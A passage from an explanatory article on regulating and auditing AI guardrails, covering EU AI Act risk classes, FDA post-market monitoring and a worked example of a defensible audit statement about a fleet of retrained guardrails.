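| Blocks insults in a shop's chatbot | Not high-risk |
| Screens the output of a system that ranks job applicants | Part of a high-risk system, whose provider must account for it |
| Stops an AI agent from sending dangerous commands to a power grid | Probably high-risk itself, as a safety component of critical infrastructure |

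In the second case, the vendor must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider therefore has a legal basis for requesting test results for the variant it uses. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so these filters, which are the most like guardrails, are subject to lighter requirements than the lending systems they are used alongside.

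### Evidence from systems in use

Even in medicine, regulators haven't settled how to measure AI after release. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor these devices.

*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* proposes that hospitals do much of the testing and monitoring. Before using a system, a hospital would test it on local cases with answers confirmed by experts, lab results or follow-up scans. Checking every case afterward is unrealistic, so staff would review cases where the radiologist overruled the AI, along with safety incidents and other disagreements. Reviewing these cases is a good way to find faults, but the hospital can't calculate a detection rate from them unless it also records each case's chance of being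 checked.

No guardrail vendor or audit standard appears to require a current detection rate from every site. Splunk comes closest by requiring at least 300 labelled examples, but only when a customer trains a model. An auditor of a guardrail fleet therefore has to define the claim about detection rates before checking it.

### Two audit statements for one fleet

Suppose a vendor has 200 sites, each of which retrains its guardrail every month. The base guardrail caught 95% of harmful items in its release test. In November 2026, an auditor chooses 47 sites at random, and all of them agree. The vendor pauses retraining for the week. The auditor runs each site's live guardrail on the same 200 harmful requests, half for instructions on making weapons and half for help with stealing accounts, and on 1,000 harmless ones. A site passes if it flags at least 160 of the harmful requests and no more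 than 50 of the harmless ones. All 47 sites pass.

The vendor's marketing department drafts this statement:

> An independent audit has confirmed that our guardrail blocks 95% of harmful content for every customer.

The auditor did not confirm the vendor's claim of a 95% detection rate. That figure comes from the release test, and the tested weights may no longer be running anywhere. The auditor didn't visit 153 of the customers and tested only two types of harm. The vendor's statement also has no date, so the vendor could still be using it after dozens of retrainings.

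The auditor could defend this one:

> From November 9 to 13, 2026, we tested the live guardrails at 47 of the vendor's 200 sites. We chose the sites at random, and none declined. Each guardrail flagged at least 160 of 200 requests for weapons instructions or help with account theft, and at most 50 of 1,000 harmless requests. We are 95% confident that, during that week, at least 190 of the 200 sites would have flagged more than 70% of harmful requests like those in our test. This finding does not cover other types of harm, new methods of attack or customers' own rules. The vendor may cite it as current evidence until December 13, 2026, or until it changes the base guardrail or the update rule, whichever comes first.

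The number of sites and the 70% floor come from the same calculations as the 59-site rule. The expiry date rests on a judgment about how quickly the fleet changes. If the fleet had a 3% chance each month of dropping below the standard, confidence would fall to about 92% by December 13.

Customers may find 70% disappointing. The auditor could support a floor of 85% by raising the pass mark to 186 out of 200, but about nine in ten sites with a true detection rate of 90% would then fail. Using more test requests would reduce those failures but wouldn't help with the ten sites that the statement leaves out.
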